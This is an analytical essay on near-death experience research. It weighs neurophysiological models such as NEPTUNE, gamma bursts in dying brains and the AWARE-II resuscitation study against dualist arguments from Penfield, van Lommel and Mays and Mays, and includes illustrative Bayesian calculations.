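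They also think some people are more susceptible, either because they easily become absorbed and detached in daily life or because parts of dreaming sleep intrude into their waking hours. Such intrusions affect about a quarter of the population, and three studies found that people who have had NDEs are especially prone to them. In dreaming sleep, the muscles go limp, the brain produces vivid scenes, and the TPJ may partly shut down. Reduced blood flow to the brainstem might therefore cause waking and dreaming to mix.

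The evolutionary part of the theory compares NDEs to the way some animals play dead when they can't fight or flee. Lying still may deter a predator, and lying flat improves blood flow to the brain. The neurologist Birk Engmann objected that people also have NDEs when they are in no danger. *Reply to 'Perils and pitfalls of near-death experience research'* (Martial, Fritz and colleagues, 2025) answers that only some components, such as limpness and detachment, need to have helped survival, and only in some situations. This is possible, but it makes the evolutionary idea harder to test. The rest of the theory doesn't depend on that idea.

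The early steps of the chain are well-established physiology. The fifth is inferred largely from the resemblance between NDEs and drug states, since nobody has measured these transmitters in a person's brain during an NDE. The animal evidence is also uneven, because the six- to eightfold rise in noradrenaline that Martial and colleagues cite was measured in rats' blood, not their brains.

The model also has to explain why only a minority of survivors report an NDE. If every cardiac arrest floods the brain with serotonin, the flood alone can't account for the difference, but susceptibility and memory might. Martial and colleagues admit that they don't know which parts of the chain are necessary or sufficient, and that the model doesn't cover features such as apparent glimpses of the future. They attribute some other features, including the border, partly to how people interpret the experience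 after they recover.

Martial and colleagues say they leave dualist theories out of NEPTUNE because these theories lack empirical support from neuroscience, and because it is a basic principle of neuroscience that the brain gives rise to experience. In their reply to Engmann, they assign dualism to religion and philosophy. Excluding dualism is a reasonable way to set up a programme of brain research, but a model that assumes the brain produces experience can't also be evidence that it does. An interactionist dualist could accept the model's whole chain of events as an account of how a changing brain affects the mind.

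### Bursts of fast activity in dying brains

EEG activity normally slows and then disappears soon after the heart stops, so it is unclear when the brain could produce a vivid experience. In 2013 Jimo Borjigin and colleagues at the University of Michigan stopped the hearts of anaesthetized rats with potassium chloride. According to Shaw (2024), in *The gamma-band activity model of the near-death experience*, the rats' brains produced a burst of gamma waves, fast rhythms of around 40 cycles per second, about ten seconds after the arrest. The burst lasted up to 20 seconds, and the waves were stronger and more synchronized than when the rats were awake. Many researchers associate gamma waves with perception and attention, so Borjigin's team suggested that the dying brain might briefly be highly alert.

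Similar bursts occur when animals lose oxygen in other ways. Charpier (2023), in *Between life and death*, describes cats that breathed pure nitrogen. Their EEG did not change at first, but within 10 to 20 seconds it showed fast waves like those of an aroused animal, then slow waves, and then went flat. Rats that stopped breathing had fast waves within 10 to 35 seconds, and their EEG went flat after about 30 to 60 seconds. The fast activity seems to begin when lack of oxygen raises glutamate levels and makes neurons release more transmitter, which broadly matches the mechanism proposed in NEPTUNE.

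In 2023, the Michigan group reported on EEGs from four comatose patients, recorded before and after doctors withdrew ventilator support. Two of them had a burst of gamma waves that began within seconds, grew as oxygen ran out and stopped after about five minutes. According to Martial and colleagues, communication between the two hemispheres increased in these patients, as did connections within a region at the back of the brain that some researchers think is essential for conscious perception. Both patients died, so nobody could ask them what, if anything, they had experienced.

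There were earlier hints of this in people. In 2009 Lakhmir Chawla and colleagues reported brief surges of electrical activity, typically 30 to 80 seconds long, in seven dying patients whose blood pressure had disappeared. Among 35 more patients they studied later, none who were already brain-dead had a surge, but almost half of the others did. For most of the 2009 patients, the monitor gave only a single score for alertness, so the surges may not have been gamma waves. In another case, an 87-year-old man's gamma waves increased in the 30 seconds before his heart stopped, but not afterwards. Greyson and two colleagues objected that the gamma waves remaining after the arrest were strong only relative to his other brain rhythms, which had weakened even more.

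Greyson also raised four objections to the rat study, and Borjigin's team answered most of them:

- The brain's total electrical activity had collapsed, so it could hardly be highly alert. The team replied that the strength and coordination of the gamma waves matter more than the total.
- Every rat had a burst, but only a minority of patients report an NDE. The team replied that patients differ far more than laboratory rats do, and that many may forget.
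- Earlier recordings from patients had not shown such bursts. The team replied that electrodes on the scalp are less sensitive than electrodes under the skull, and that it had analysed the signals differently.
- Many NDEs happen under general anaesthesia, which does not normally produce a burst. Shaw reports no direct answer.

The later patient studies have weakened the third objection. The second is still a problem. Forgetting is a convenient answer to it, but nobody can check whether these patients forgot.

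Shaw himself doubts that the bursts cause NDEs. Muscles also produce fast electrical signals, which can be mistaken for gamma activity in the brain. When researchers temporarily paralysed two men, the apparent gamma activity at their scalps fell by a factor of 10 to 200. But Shaw doesn't think muscles explain the bursts at death, because the bursts also occur in animals killed by decapitation and in patients who show no movement.

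He relies more on a comparison with drugs. DMT and ketamine cause experiences that resemble NDEs, but their most obvious effect on the EEG is an increase in slow waves. If a burst of gamma waves caused NDEs, he argues, these drugs should produce one too. He concedes that more precise analyses have found increased gamma activity with both drugs, which weakens the argument considerably. The comparison still suggests that researchers were too quick to treat fast waves as characteristic of NDEs, especially since the experiences during faints occurred alongside slow waves.

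Shaw proposes that the bursts come from the amygdala, deep in the temporal lobe, and that electrodes over the cortex pick them up from a distance. He relies on a Soviet experiment, published in 1984, in which physiologists stopped the hearts of anaesthetized dogs and revived them. About half an hour into resuscitation, bursts from the amygdala appeared in recordings from all over the cortex, which was otherwise almost silent. The bursts weakened or disappeared when the researchers destroyed the amygdala.

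This is weak evidence about the rats, because the dogs' bursts came half an hour later instead of ten seconds later, and their rhythm was only about a quarter as fast. Shaw suggests that the rhythm was slower because of species differences and the dogs' ether anaesthesia. Charpier reports more direct evidence against Shaw's view. In suffocating rats, recordings from inside individual neurons in the cortex showed these cells firing in time with the fast waves above them. Some of the signal may still come from deeper down, but the cortex seems to take part.

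These experiments show that brain activity doesn't simply fade as the brain loses oxygen. For a short period, the brain is over-excited and might support an experience, though none of the experiments shows that a dying animal or person has one.

### Recording patients during resuscitation

Rats and patients who die can't describe what they experienced, so Sam Parnia's team tried to record the brain activity of people who might survive. The study, AWARE-II, ran at 25 hospitals. According to NYU Langone, it took place in the United States and the United Kingdom between May 2017 and March 2020. During resuscitation, staff measured brain activity and oxygen. They also tested whether patients were aware of anything by displaying an image on a computer and playing a sound through headphones.

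Parnia, Keshavarz Shirazi and colleagues (2023), in *AWAreness during REsuscitation*, report that only 53 of the 567 patients survived. The team interviewed 28 of them. Eleven (39%) had memories or perceptions that suggested consciousness. The team's categories were:

- regaining consciousness during chest compressions (2 people)
- waking from coma afterwards (2)
- dreamlike experiences (3)
- a "transcendent recalled experience of death", the team's term for an authentic NDE (6)

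These categories add up to 13, so some people may belong to more than one. The six are 21% of the 28 people interviewed. Karo treats the 21% as a share of those who had memories, which would mean only two or three people.

Nobody identified the image, and one person identified the sound. The test had little chance of detecting anyone who had seen the image, because only 28 people could be questioned and most of them remembered nothing. The failure to identify it is therefore only slight evidence against accurate perception in NDEs. The single correct answer about the sound is also only slight evidence of awareness during the arrest.

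The EEG results attracted more attention. The team reported rhythms it considered consistent with consciousness as late as 35 to 60 minutes into resuscitation, although the brain was severely short of blood. *Relationship between cortical electrical responsiveness and changes in regional cerebral oxygenation (rSO2)* (Huppert, Roellke and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller analysis. The team had monitored 85 arrests, lasting a median of 31 minutes, and obtained readable recordings from 53 of them.

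| Pattern in the readable recordings | Share | Latest appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed activity | 47% | Not reported |
| Delta waves | 22% | 60 minutes |
| Theta waves | 12% | 60 minutes |
| Alpha waves | 6% | 35 minutes |
| Abnormal activity, such as seizure patterns | 13% | Not reported |

The researchers call the three rhythms in the middle rows near-normal, but more than half of that activity was delta. Delta waves occur in healthy people during deep sleep, and Shaw notes that they also dominate the EEG in most comas. Even alpha waves, which are typical of relaxed wakefulness, sometimes appear in deeply comatose patients. A near-normal EEG therefore shows that the cortex was active, but not that the patient was conscious.

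Karo reports that Greyson and Pim van Lommel, a Dutch cardiologist, think the activity was probably an artefact of the chest compressions, because none of the patients who had it reported an NDE. The lack of reported NDEs doesn't support this conclusion, since real brain activity can occur without an experience that the patient remembers.

Huppert and colleagues also have some evidence that the activity was real. Delta and theta waves appeared only when the brain's oxygen saturation was at least 16%, and alpha waves only above 40%. Patients with alpha waves were more likely to regain a heartbeat. These findings don't entirely rule out an artefact, because stronger compressions could deliver more oxygen and shake the electrodes more. But real brain activity would more simply explain why a particular rhythm depended on oxygen and was associated with regaining a heartbeat.

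### Can a brain without fuel produce an experience?

Karo's main objection is that most explanations involve a single disturbance, such as a flood of serotonin, and depend on the tacit assumption that the rest of the brain works more or less normally. But the EEG goes flat within 10 to 20 seconds of a cardiac arrest. He argues that there is little point in discussing how a drug-like chemical affects brain regions that have shut down.

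He extends this into a dilemma for anyone who relies on the late bursts of activity. If the bursts are random, they can't explain a lucid and orderly experience. If they do support one, then a brain without an energy supply can produce something more vivid than ordinary waking life, and neuroscientists will have to revise their basic understanding of the brain. Parnia similarly asks in *Lucid Dying* how a brain could "drive itself" with no supply of energy. Karo compares the idea to a car that runs with an empty tank and a dead battery.

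The objection is strong against any theory that doesn't account for how badly an arrest damages brain function. But it depends on there being no energy left, and the evidence suggests that the brain often has some, because neurons don't run out the moment blood stops flowing. In the suffocating rats, the neurons' average electric charge was close to normal during the fast burst. Charpier explains that this means their pumps, which use a lot of energy, were still working. A burst that begins ten seconds after the heart stops can use the energy that remains.

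Activity 30 or 60 minutes later needs a different explanation. One is that chest compressions push some blood to the brain. According to *Analgesic Use in Patients during Cardio-Pulmonary Resuscitation*, this is sometimes enough to wake the patient, who may groan, open their eyes or struggle with the staff. Others show no outward sign but later remember what they saw and heard. The patients in AWARE-II still had an average brain oxygen saturation of 43%, which is low, and two of those interviewed had regained consciousness during compressions. *Lapses of the Heart*, a study of what cardiac arrest patients remember, adds that areas of the brain with no blood flow, low flow and increased flow may exist side by side for some time, so one part could be active while another is inactive.

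A flat EEG is also weaker evidence of an inactive brain than it sounds. In *Reply to 'Limitations of neurocentric models for near-death experiences'* (Martial, Fritz and colleagues, 2025), NEPTUNE's developers answer two critics who had described NDEs as occurring with no activity in the cortex. They reply that scalp electrodes are poor at detecting activity deep in the brain or in small areas. They also object to calling such a brain dead, because death means the brain has permanently stopped working, and these patients recovered. Karo's complaint that, according to neuroscience, "live brains and dead brains" would produce the same kind of consciousness depends on counting these patients' brains as dead.

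These replies show that some brain activity is possible during an arrest, but, as Karo points out, nobody has shown that it is enough for an experience as rich as an NDE. Waking up confused during chest compressions is very different from meeting one's dead grandmother in a world of light. The replies would also do little to explain an NDE that researchers could date to a period of several minutes without any blood flow, though AWARE-II produced no such case.

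Karo also compares the explanations to leaking buckets, and says that ten of them hold water no better than one. Combining them won't help if they all fail because the brain has stopped working. But it's reasonable to combine them if they explain different parts of the experience, for example if endorphins explain the calm but not the visions, and serotonin explains the visions but not the lasting memory. NEPTUNE combines explanations in this way, and its weakness is a lack of measurements rather than the number of explanations it uses.

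Parnia concludes from the recordings that a failing brain releases brakes that normally restrict consciousness, giving people access to a wider reality. His group has also proposed that severe lack of blood activates dormant pathways in the brain. Martial's group answers, in *Reply to 'Recalled experiences of death'*, that no study of humans or animals has found such pathways, while over-excited neurons and disturbed transmitters are well documented. Parnia's position is also in tension with his group's suggestion that the returning rhythms may be a marker of lucid experience during an arrest. If they are, that is a reason to think the experience occurred while the brain was at least partly working again.

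### The problem of timing

Most of this dispute would be easier to resolve if anyone knew when NDEs happen. No researcher has matched a reported NDE during cardiac arrest to a recorded state of the brain. There are three possible periods:

- Before the EEG goes flat. Charpier describes a patient whose heart stopped briefly during a faint and whose EEG was flat about ten seconds after the last heartbeat. In that interval, a brain that is losing its oxygen may become over-excited.
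- During the arrest, if compressions restore enough blood flow, or if experience doesn't need a working brain.
- During recovery. Martial and colleagues cite recordings from inside rats' neurons which suggest that the slow return of brain function is a more likely time for an NDE than any fast burst.

People who have had an NDE usually feel certain that it happened during the arrest. Karo accepts this and rejects explanations that place the experience earlier or later, partly because Parnia's definition of these experiences requires a loss of consciousness. But a definition can't establish when an experience happened, because one that took place during recovery would just fall outside the definition, however much it resembled one that met it.

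Medical Brief's *The science behind near-death experiences* (2026) describes Miasha Gilliam-El, a nurse whose heart failed in 2012, three days after she gave birth. She remembered watching from above as staff compressed her chest and tried to put a tube down her throat, and seeing the heart monitor go flat. She remembered then moving through a tunnel, walking peacefully while holding someone's hand, and hearing a voice say "Not yet" before she returned to her body.

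The clear order of her account doesn't show when she experienced each part, though the first part seems to refer to events that can be dated. She may have perceived some of the scene as she was losing or regaining consciousness, and she knew from her work what a resuscitation looks like. Her memory could also have combined real perceptions with a later vision. Or she may have seen the events as they happened, as she believes. Her account alone isn't enough to tell which of these happened, and nothing in the tunnel or the walk indicates when she experienced them.

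An EEG alone won't show when an NDE happened, because many of the patients recorded die and many survivors remember nothing. Researchers also need the patient to report something that occurred at a known moment, such as the sound in AWARE-II. Even that would show only when the patient heard the sound, unless hearing it was clearly part of the NDE.

Fainting studies come closest to overcoming these difficulties, because researchers know when the faint begins and ends, and the volunteers can describe it immediately afterwards. But the volunteers may have had their experiences as they lost consciousness or came round. The faints also last only a few seconds, so they can't show what happens during a half-hour cardiac arrest.

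Two kinds of study may narrow the gap. Martial and three colleagues are using video and EEG to follow patients from the moment they enter the resuscitation room at the University Hospital of Liège. In some heart operations, surgeons cool the patient deeply and stop the circulation on purpose, so they know exactly when blood flow ended and resumed. *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, a feasibility study published in 2025, explores whether researchers can test awareness under those conditions, though cooling and anaesthesia make such patients different from people whose hearts stop unexpectedly.

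### Are these experiences hallucinations?

Pehlivanova and Greyson accept that physical events typically trigger NDEs but deny that such events fully account for them. Apart from their criticisms of electrical stimulation, they object to NEPTUNE's comparison of NDEs with hallucinations. According to the UVA School of Medicine, they argue that neurological hallucinations typically involve only one sense and are soon forgotten. In an NDE, people may see, hear, smell and touch someone they know, and remember it vividly for decades.

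In their reply to critics of "neurocentric" models, Martial and colleagues quote a standard psychiatric definition of a hallucination as a perception that seems completely real but has no external stimulus. The definition does not specify how many senses must be involved or how long the memory must last. They add that strong emotion, immersive scenes and a coherent story also occur in other hallucinations.

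Drug research supports them on both points, since DMT users describe whole worlds and participants in the Good Friday experiment still valued their experience 25 years later. Pehlivanova and Greyson's contrast may hold for the hallucinations that neurologists most often treat, but not for every hallucination with a known cause in the brain. Martial and colleagues suggest that noradrenaline released under stress, and the adrenaline that doctors inject during resuscitation, might also help to fix an NDE in memory.

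The psychiatric definition doesn't settle the matter either, because it applies to NDEs only if no external stimulus caused what the person perceived, which is disputed. Pehlivanova and Greyson say that NEPTUNE's developers ignored evidence from hospital staff who had confirmed details of patients' accounts, such as how many people were in the room. Martial's group doesn't regard any such perception as verified, but accepts that some patients who seem unconscious may still perceive their surroundings, though not necessarily by sight, as occasionally happens under general anaesthesia. A patient who heard several voices, for example, might well know how many people were present.

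Another part of the objection, that the figure people see is so often a dead relative, is harder to explain with NEPTUNE. Serotonin acting on the visual cortex might explain why someone sees a figure, but not who it is. Martial and colleagues suggest that beliefs and expectations fill in the content when the senses supply little information, and a person who thinks they are dying has an obvious reason to think of the dead. But this doesn't explain why DMT users who feel they are dying so rarely meet dead relatives.

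## The inference from induced experience to physicalism

A drug, an electrode or a faint can bring on at least part of what people report in mystical and near-death experiences (NDEs). Many people infer from this that the mind is physical. This is the argument from induced experience, and it has five steps:

1. Interventions on the brain produce experiences of this kind.
2. The induced experiences match the spontaneous ones.
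3. So the spontaneous experiences have causes in the brain too.
4. If something has sufficient causes in the brain, nothing non-physical is needed to explain it.
5. So the induced experiences support physicalism.

Experiments leave little doubt that electric current, drugs and loss of blood flow can produce such experiences, although weak magnetic fields probably can't. Psilocybin can cause an experience very close to a spontaneous mystical one, but no method reliably reproduces a full NDE. The more serious difficulties lie in drawing a conclusion about the mind from these similarities.

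### Does a matching experience have a matching cause?

Opponents of physicalism disagree about how closely induced experiences match NDEs. The Dutch cardiologist Pim van Lommel (2013), in *Non-local Consciousness*, argues that they usually differ. He writes that nobody has induced a real out-of-body experience, by which he means one with accurate perception from above the body. He also thinks that drugs bring back only fragments of the past, unlike the panoramic life review of an NDE, and rarely transform people. The claim about transformation is hard to accept, given how highly participants in the Good Friday experiment still valued it 25 years later.

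Robert and Suzanne Mays, who believe in a non-material mind, accept that a drug can bring on a genuine NDE. Their 2017 article, reprinted in the International Association for Near-Death Studies' *A Critique of Physicalist Interpretations of Near-Death Experiences*, discusses a man called Eric who took LSD with a friend in the late 1970s. At first he had disjointed visions, such as smoke rings coming out of his skin, but then he felt himself leave his body and travel through a tunnel of light, and he had a life review. The Mayses say that this later part of the trip resembled an NDE because it was one, and that LSD had merely triggered it. So even if a drug experience matched an NDE perfectly, someone could accept the match without accepting physicalism.

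Similar experiences can also have different causes. If stimulating someone's brain with an electrode makes them see a flash, the flash they saw yesterday could still have come from a lamp. Likewise, a drug-induced feeling of meeting God can't show what caused a monk to have the same feeling.

This objection is sound, but it applies to only part of the inference. The visual cortex is active whether a lamp or an electrode causes the flash, and the cases differ in what started the activity. The match gives physicalists some reason to think that a monk's experience probably involves brain activity similar to that in a drug-induced one. But to conclude that nothing outside the monk's brain started that activity, they need evidence about the monk.

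Even the brain activity behind similar experiences might differ. Ketamine, *Salvia* and LSD act on different receptors, yet people describe some of the same features after taking each of them. *Explaining Near-Death Experiences* (Mays and Mays, 2015) accounts for such variety by distinguishing triggers, such as cardiac arrest, meditation and sleep, from a "proximate" cause, the last step before the experience. Because NDEs in all these circumstances had similar scores on the Greyson scale, Mays and Mays think they share one proximate cause. They consider a shared brain circuit, which should leave markers such as a characteristic EEG pattern or a rise in certain neurotransmitters, but prefer the explanation that the mind separates from the body.

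Similar scores are weak evidence for a single cause, because two people can get the same total without sharing any feature. The separation theory also fails to meet Mays and Mays's requirement that any explanation account for why one person in cardiac arrest has an NDE and another doesn't. They answer that the mind separated in one case and not in the other, but they don't explain why it separated in only one.

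### From a cause in the brain to a physical mind

Even if every spontaneous mystical experience has a cause in the brain, something non-physical might also be needed, because a cause may be sufficient only when other conditions are met. Turning the key starts a car only if there is fuel in the tank. When a few milliamperes in the insula made a man in Geneva blissful, the current was sufficient given everything else about him. If people have non-physical minds, that may have included his. No experimenter can remove a non-physical mind to see whether the current still works without it.

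Interactionist dualists can therefore accept every laboratory result. Mays and Mays defend a version in which a living person's mind normally depends completely on the brain's electrical activity to be conscious, so drugs and brain damage impair thought and perception. They suggest that the mind and brain interact at the apical dendrites, long branches that some neurons in the cortex extend to its surface. Signals in the branches of cells in the second and third layers would affect the mind, and the mind would make cells in the fifth layer fire by opening channels in their branches.

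This proposal is more specific than most dualist theories, and it ought to be testable. If it is right, some neurons in the fifth layer should fire without a physical cause. Mays and Mays believe that experiments could demonstrate the interaction, but they cite no experiment that has done so.

Physicalists have a good reply based on simplicity. If physical causes fully explain why each neuron fires, a non-physical mind isn't needed to explain brain activity, and there is little reason to believe in one that interacts with the brain. But this reply depends on the general success of physics and biology in explaining what cells do, so induced mystical experiences don't make it any stronger.

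It also has less force against property dualism. Property dualists can agree that a brain state is sufficient for an experience and that no separate mind affects the neurons, but they deny that the experience consists of the brain state. When a rock falls into a pond, it causes a wave, but the wave consists of moving water. Physicalists would say that activity in the insula is related to bliss more as the moving water is to the wave than as the rock is. Stimulating the insula can't show which comparison is right, because on both views bliss accompanies the activity.

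Philosophers usually argue about physicalism in other ways. Mitchell-Yellin and Fischer mention the knowledge argument, in which someone blind from birth knows every physical fact about seeing red and then gains sight. If she learns something new when she first sees red, the physical facts seem not to include everything there is to know about seeing it. The same example would work with a neuroscientist who knows everything about the insula but has never felt ecstasy. Switching on an electrode would give her the experience, but philosophers would disagree about what she had learned from it, as they do about red.

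### How much should the evidence change anyone's mind?

An argument can support a conclusion without proving it. One way to measure the support is to compare how probable the evidence would be under each of two theories. The more the two probabilities differ, the more the evidence favours the theory that makes it more probable.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose someone thinks physicalism and interactionist dualism equally likely before hearing of any experiment. If physicalism is true, they think there is a 0.95 probability that researchers will find ways to induce mystical and near-death-like experiences. If interactionist dualism is true, they put it at 0.8, because electrical stimulation might have affected only movement and the senses. After learning that induction works, they should raise their probability for physicalism only from 50% to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.8), or about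 54%.

The result is very different if the rival view is that such experiences never depend on the brain. Someone who held that view would be surprised if psilocybin induced one, so they might give that outcome a probability of 0.1.

| Rival to physicalism | Probability of successful induction if the rival is true | Probability of physicalism afterwards, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Property dualism | 0.95 | 50% |
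| Interactionist dualism | 0.8 | 54% |
| Such experiences never depend on the brain | 0.1 | 90% |

Someone who began by giving physicalism, interactionist dualism and the independence view a probability of one third each would end with about 51%, 43% and 5%. The independence view loses most of its probability, some of it to interactionist dualism. The experiments therefore discredit one non-physical view of religious experience but give little reason to reject dualism.

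More experiments may not settle the matter, because their findings are not independent. If they were, ten findings that each favoured physicalism by 0.95 to 0.8 would raise its probability from 50% to about 85%. But an interactionist who has learned that psilocybin can induce a mystical experience will expect mescaline to do so too, so the second discovery favours neither side.

Much of the evidence was also available before the research began. Everybody knew that alcohol alters mood and that a blow to the head can cause unconsciousness, and interactionists had already accommodated both. The experiments matter most to people who accepted all this but thought mystical experiences or NDEs were an exception.

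### What Penfield's electrodes never produced

If the brain could be made to produce every kind of mental event, interactionists would find it hard to say what the non-physical mind contributes. They therefore have reason to look for something that brain stimulation can't produce, and Wilder Penfield believed he had found it.

Penfield operated on perhaps a thousand people with epilepsy, many of them awake. According to the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor, interviewed by Mind Matters (2020), Penfield began his career as a materialist and was describing the brain in mechanistic terms as late as 1950. He later came to think that the mechanism needed an operator, and he defended dualism in *The Mystery of the Mind* (Penfield, 1975).

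His argument rests on what decades of stimulation never produced. Egnor explains in Mind Matters (2024) that Penfield could make patients move a limb, see flashes, feel something on their skin, have an emotion or recall a memory, but he never made anyone do arithmetic or think an abstract thought. Nor did the current make patients believe or decide anything. When it moved an arm, they felt that they had not willed the movement. Penfield's defenders say that if the brain produced belief and will as it produces sensation, an electrode should eventually have triggered them.

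Critics accept most of the observations. Discover's *We Really Are Sorry, But Your Soul is Still Dead* agrees that stimulating single points tends to cause sensations and movements that seem to come from outside, but denies that this supports dualism. One reason is that an electrode is a crude instrument. A critic quoted in Mind Matters (2025) points out that every task involves many brain areas working together, and calls it close to absurd to expect one electrode to activate such a network. Similarly, poking a computer's circuit board with a live wire may make the screen flicker but won't produce a correct tax return, and that failure isn't evidence that the computer has a soul.

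The same critic grants that some networks may have local trigger points, because Penfield evoked complex memories. His defenders can then fairly ask why one electrode can set off a memory but not a calculation. One possible answer is that the brain can complete a stored memory from a part of it, whereas a calculation requires steps in the right order. This is only a guess, but it shows that physicalists needn't expect electrodes to produce arithmetic.

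They also needn't be surprised that patients disown the movements. A person reaching for a cup normally has a reason to reach, then prepares the movement. Current applied to the movement area produces movement without those stages. The brain could therefore register the movement as unplanned even if planning is entirely physical.

Other findings also make Penfield's list of absences less impressive. In the Johns Hopkins dose trial, some volunteers on psilocybin became convinced that a loved one had died during the session, so a chemical can give someone a belief. The man in Geneva thought he could deal with many problems at once. At Stanford, current in the cingulate cortex made patients feel ready to face whatever was coming, which is closer to the will than a twitching arm, though it isn't a decision. An interactionist could reply that the drug or current only altered the material on which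 the mind based its own judgement. This is possible, but an interactionist could say the same if an electrode had produced a sum, so the absence of sums can't then be strong evidence for dualism.

The argument deserves some weight. With invented numbers again, suppose the probability that single electrodes never evoke abstract thought is 0.9 if interactionist dualism is true and 0.7 if physicalism is. Starting from even odds, the probability of dualism rises to about 56%. This roughly cancels physicalism's earlier rise to 54% from induced experiences. Anyone who thinks Penfield's failures should count for much more than this must also accept that his successes count. By Penfield's own test, the brain can be made to produce ecstasy and the feeling of leaving the body, just as it can be made to produce flashes of light.

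### Van Lommel's case against physicalism

Physicalists can use induced experiences more modestly, to reply to people who think NDEs refute physicalism. They then only have to show that physicalism is still a reasonable option despite NDEs, which doesn't require proving anything about the nature of mind.

Van Lommel is one of the best-known researchers who argue that NDEs refute physicalism. Between 1988 and 1992, he and his colleagues studied 344 patients at ten Dutch hospitals whom doctors had resuscitated after a cardiac arrest. Sixty-two (18%) reported an NDE. Their arrests had not lasted significantly longer than those of the other patients, and neither medication nor earlier knowledge of NDEs made a difference. All 344 had lost the blood supply to the brain, so van Lommel argues that if lack of oxygen explained NDEs, all or most of the patients should have had one.

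His main argument is that some people are conscious during cardiac arrest, while their brain isn't working. The EEG goes flat within about 20 seconds of the arrest, and he says it stays flat until the heart restarts, because chest compressions deliver only 5 to 10% of normal blood flow. Yet some survivors describe lucid thoughts and accurately report what happened around them. He concludes that the brain must receive consciousness instead of producing it.

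Van Lommel has a good answer to the usual objection that a flat EEG can miss activity deep in the brain. He says that some activity isn't enough for consciousness. Neuroscientists themselves think that consciousness requires many networks to exchange information, which a brain without blood flow should be unable to do. Physicalists who appeal to undetected activity need to explain how so little of it could support so rich an experience.

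But nobody recorded the EEGs of the Dutch patients during their arrests. Van Lommel infers that they were flat, along with those of all 562 survivors in four hospital studies, because no one was resuscitated within 20 seconds. This conflicts with his description of 30 patients whose hearts stopped during a laboratory test and whom doctors shocked back into rhythm within 15 to 30 seconds. Some of them may never have had a flat EEG. He also writes that nobody has regained consciousness during chest compressions, but two survivors in AWARE-II did.

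The finding that longer arrests did not bring more NDEs is also ambiguous. It counts against a simple theory in which less oxygen makes NDEs more likely. But if people have NDEs because the brain has stopped working, one might expect more of them when it stops for eight minutes than for two. The result would be easier to understand if NDEs occurred as consciousness faded or returned, since every survivor goes through both.

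### How much the induced experiences can answer

Mitchell-Yellin and Fischer set out two versions of the argument from NDEs. The strong version, which they attribute to van Lommel, is that any complete explanation of some NDEs *must* include something non-physical. The weaker version, which the philosopher David Chalmers suggested to them, is more cautious:

1. Some NDEs were real experiences that took place when people say they did.
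2. No known physical explanation of them is adequate.
3. Scientists already know a lot about the relevant physical mechanisms and are unlikely to discover new ones that would explain them.
4. So there is reason to be more confident that the explanation is non-physical, and that not everything is physical.

Induced experiences bear mainly on the second premise. They show that changes in a brain can produce peace, light, a sense of another world and the feeling of leaving the body, so these features don't by themselves require anything non-physical. But the volunteers who took DMT had good blood flow to the brain, so their experiences can't show that a brain could do the same several minutes into a cardiac arrest. The modest reply therefore works against the claim that no brain could produce such an experience, but it needs further support to rebut the claim that this patient's brain couldn't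 have produced it at that time.

Mitchell-Yellin and Fischer supply some of that help by questioning the first premise, on timing. They also reject the third, since neuroscience is young and its instruments keep improving. They criticize van Lommel for dismissing each physical explanation because it doesn't cover every feature of every NDE. Doctors explain heart attacks by a combination of inherited risk, cholesterol and blood pressure, and they don't rule out cholesterol as a cause just because some patients had low levels.

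They then ask whether a non-physical mind would explain any more. A patient who floated up to the ceiling would still need a brain, a tongue and lips to tell the nurse about it afterwards. What the mind saw would have to get into the brain, and van Lommel doesn't say how. Dualists have faced this question for centuries, and it doesn't refute them, but it does mean that "the mind left the body" is not yet a full explanation, just as the physical one is incomplete.

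None of this shows that physicalism is true, or that NDEs aren't what they seem. The philosopher Michael Sudduth, who is agnostic about how consciousness is related to the physical world, complains that believers in an afterlife often respond to criticism of their evidence by attacking physicalism, even if the critic never relied on it.

### Dentures, serial numbers and the charge of making excuses

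The hardest cases for physicalists to explain are those in which a patient seems to have known something they couldn't have seen or heard. A nurse told van Lommel's team about a 44-year-old man who arrived in a deep coma. While the staff were resuscitating him, the nurse took out his dentures and put them on a cart. More than a week later the man recognized the nurse, said where the dentures had gone and described the cart, with its bottles and sliding drawer.

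Mitchell-Yellin and Fischer suggest that the man felt someone remove the dentures and heard the drawer, and that his mind later built a scene from these impressions. They admit that this would be remarkable, but note that the story comes from the nurse, who doesn't quote the patient as saying he *saw* the dentures being moved. They offer a similar explanation for Pam Reynolds, who had brain surgery with her eyes taped shut and loud clicks playing in her ears, and later repeated a conversation between the staff. Her brain might have registered the voices under anaesthesia and brought them to consciousness only when she recovered.

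Mays and Mays think that such explanations are ad hoc, meaning that their authors invent them to protect a theory from awkward facts. They count three such hypotheses, plus a corollary, in a book about NDEs that Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin published in 2016. They then apply the same approach to four more cases:

- A woman with an obsession about numbers recited the 12-digit serial number on top of a respirator about six feet tall. A member of staff later climbed a ladder and read out the same number.
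- A man described a 1985 quarter lying in the dust on top of an eight-foot heart monitor, and his doctor found it there.
- A heart patient with his eyes taped shut and a drape over his head said that his surgeon had seemed to flap his arms. The surgeon had a habit of pointing with his elbows to keep his hands clean.
- A woman under general anaesthesia described an amputation in the next operating theatre, where staff put the leg in a yellow plastic bag.

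They count nine further hypotheses that a physicalist would need to explain these four cases, such as overheard remarks and lucky guesses. They say that a theory that needs so many extra hypotheses eventually becomes improbable.

The number of hypotheses is less damaging than it sounds. Mays and Mays supplied all nine themselves, and one of them, that brain waves travelled through the wall from the next operating theatre, is not something Mitchell-Yellin and Fischer propose. Needing different explanations for different stories is normal, since the stories may have different causes. An explanation becomes ad hoc when nobody can check it, and some of these are checkable. Mays and Mays agree, for example, that one could find out whether the heart patient had heard about his surgeon's habit.

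They are right, though, that "he probably overheard it" is a poor explanation of a 12-digit number. If events happened as the nurse recounted them, this case is much harder to explain than the dentures. A physicalist who simply assumes the story contains a mistake has not investigated whether it does.

Numbers that seem to show high accuracy don't help much with this question. In Janice Holden's review of 93 reports, 92% were completely accurate. According to IANDS, independent sources had confirmed 35 of the 86 accurate ones, while 13 rested on the experiencer's word alone. Mays and Mays argue that if people were guessing, researchers would have published hundreds of failures. But a patient who pictures the wrong number of doctors has less reason to report it. Pehlivanova and Greyson note that Holden acknowledged this problem. They maintain that even a few well-corroborated cases would be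 enough, which is true, but the argument then depends on how strong the evidence is for those few.

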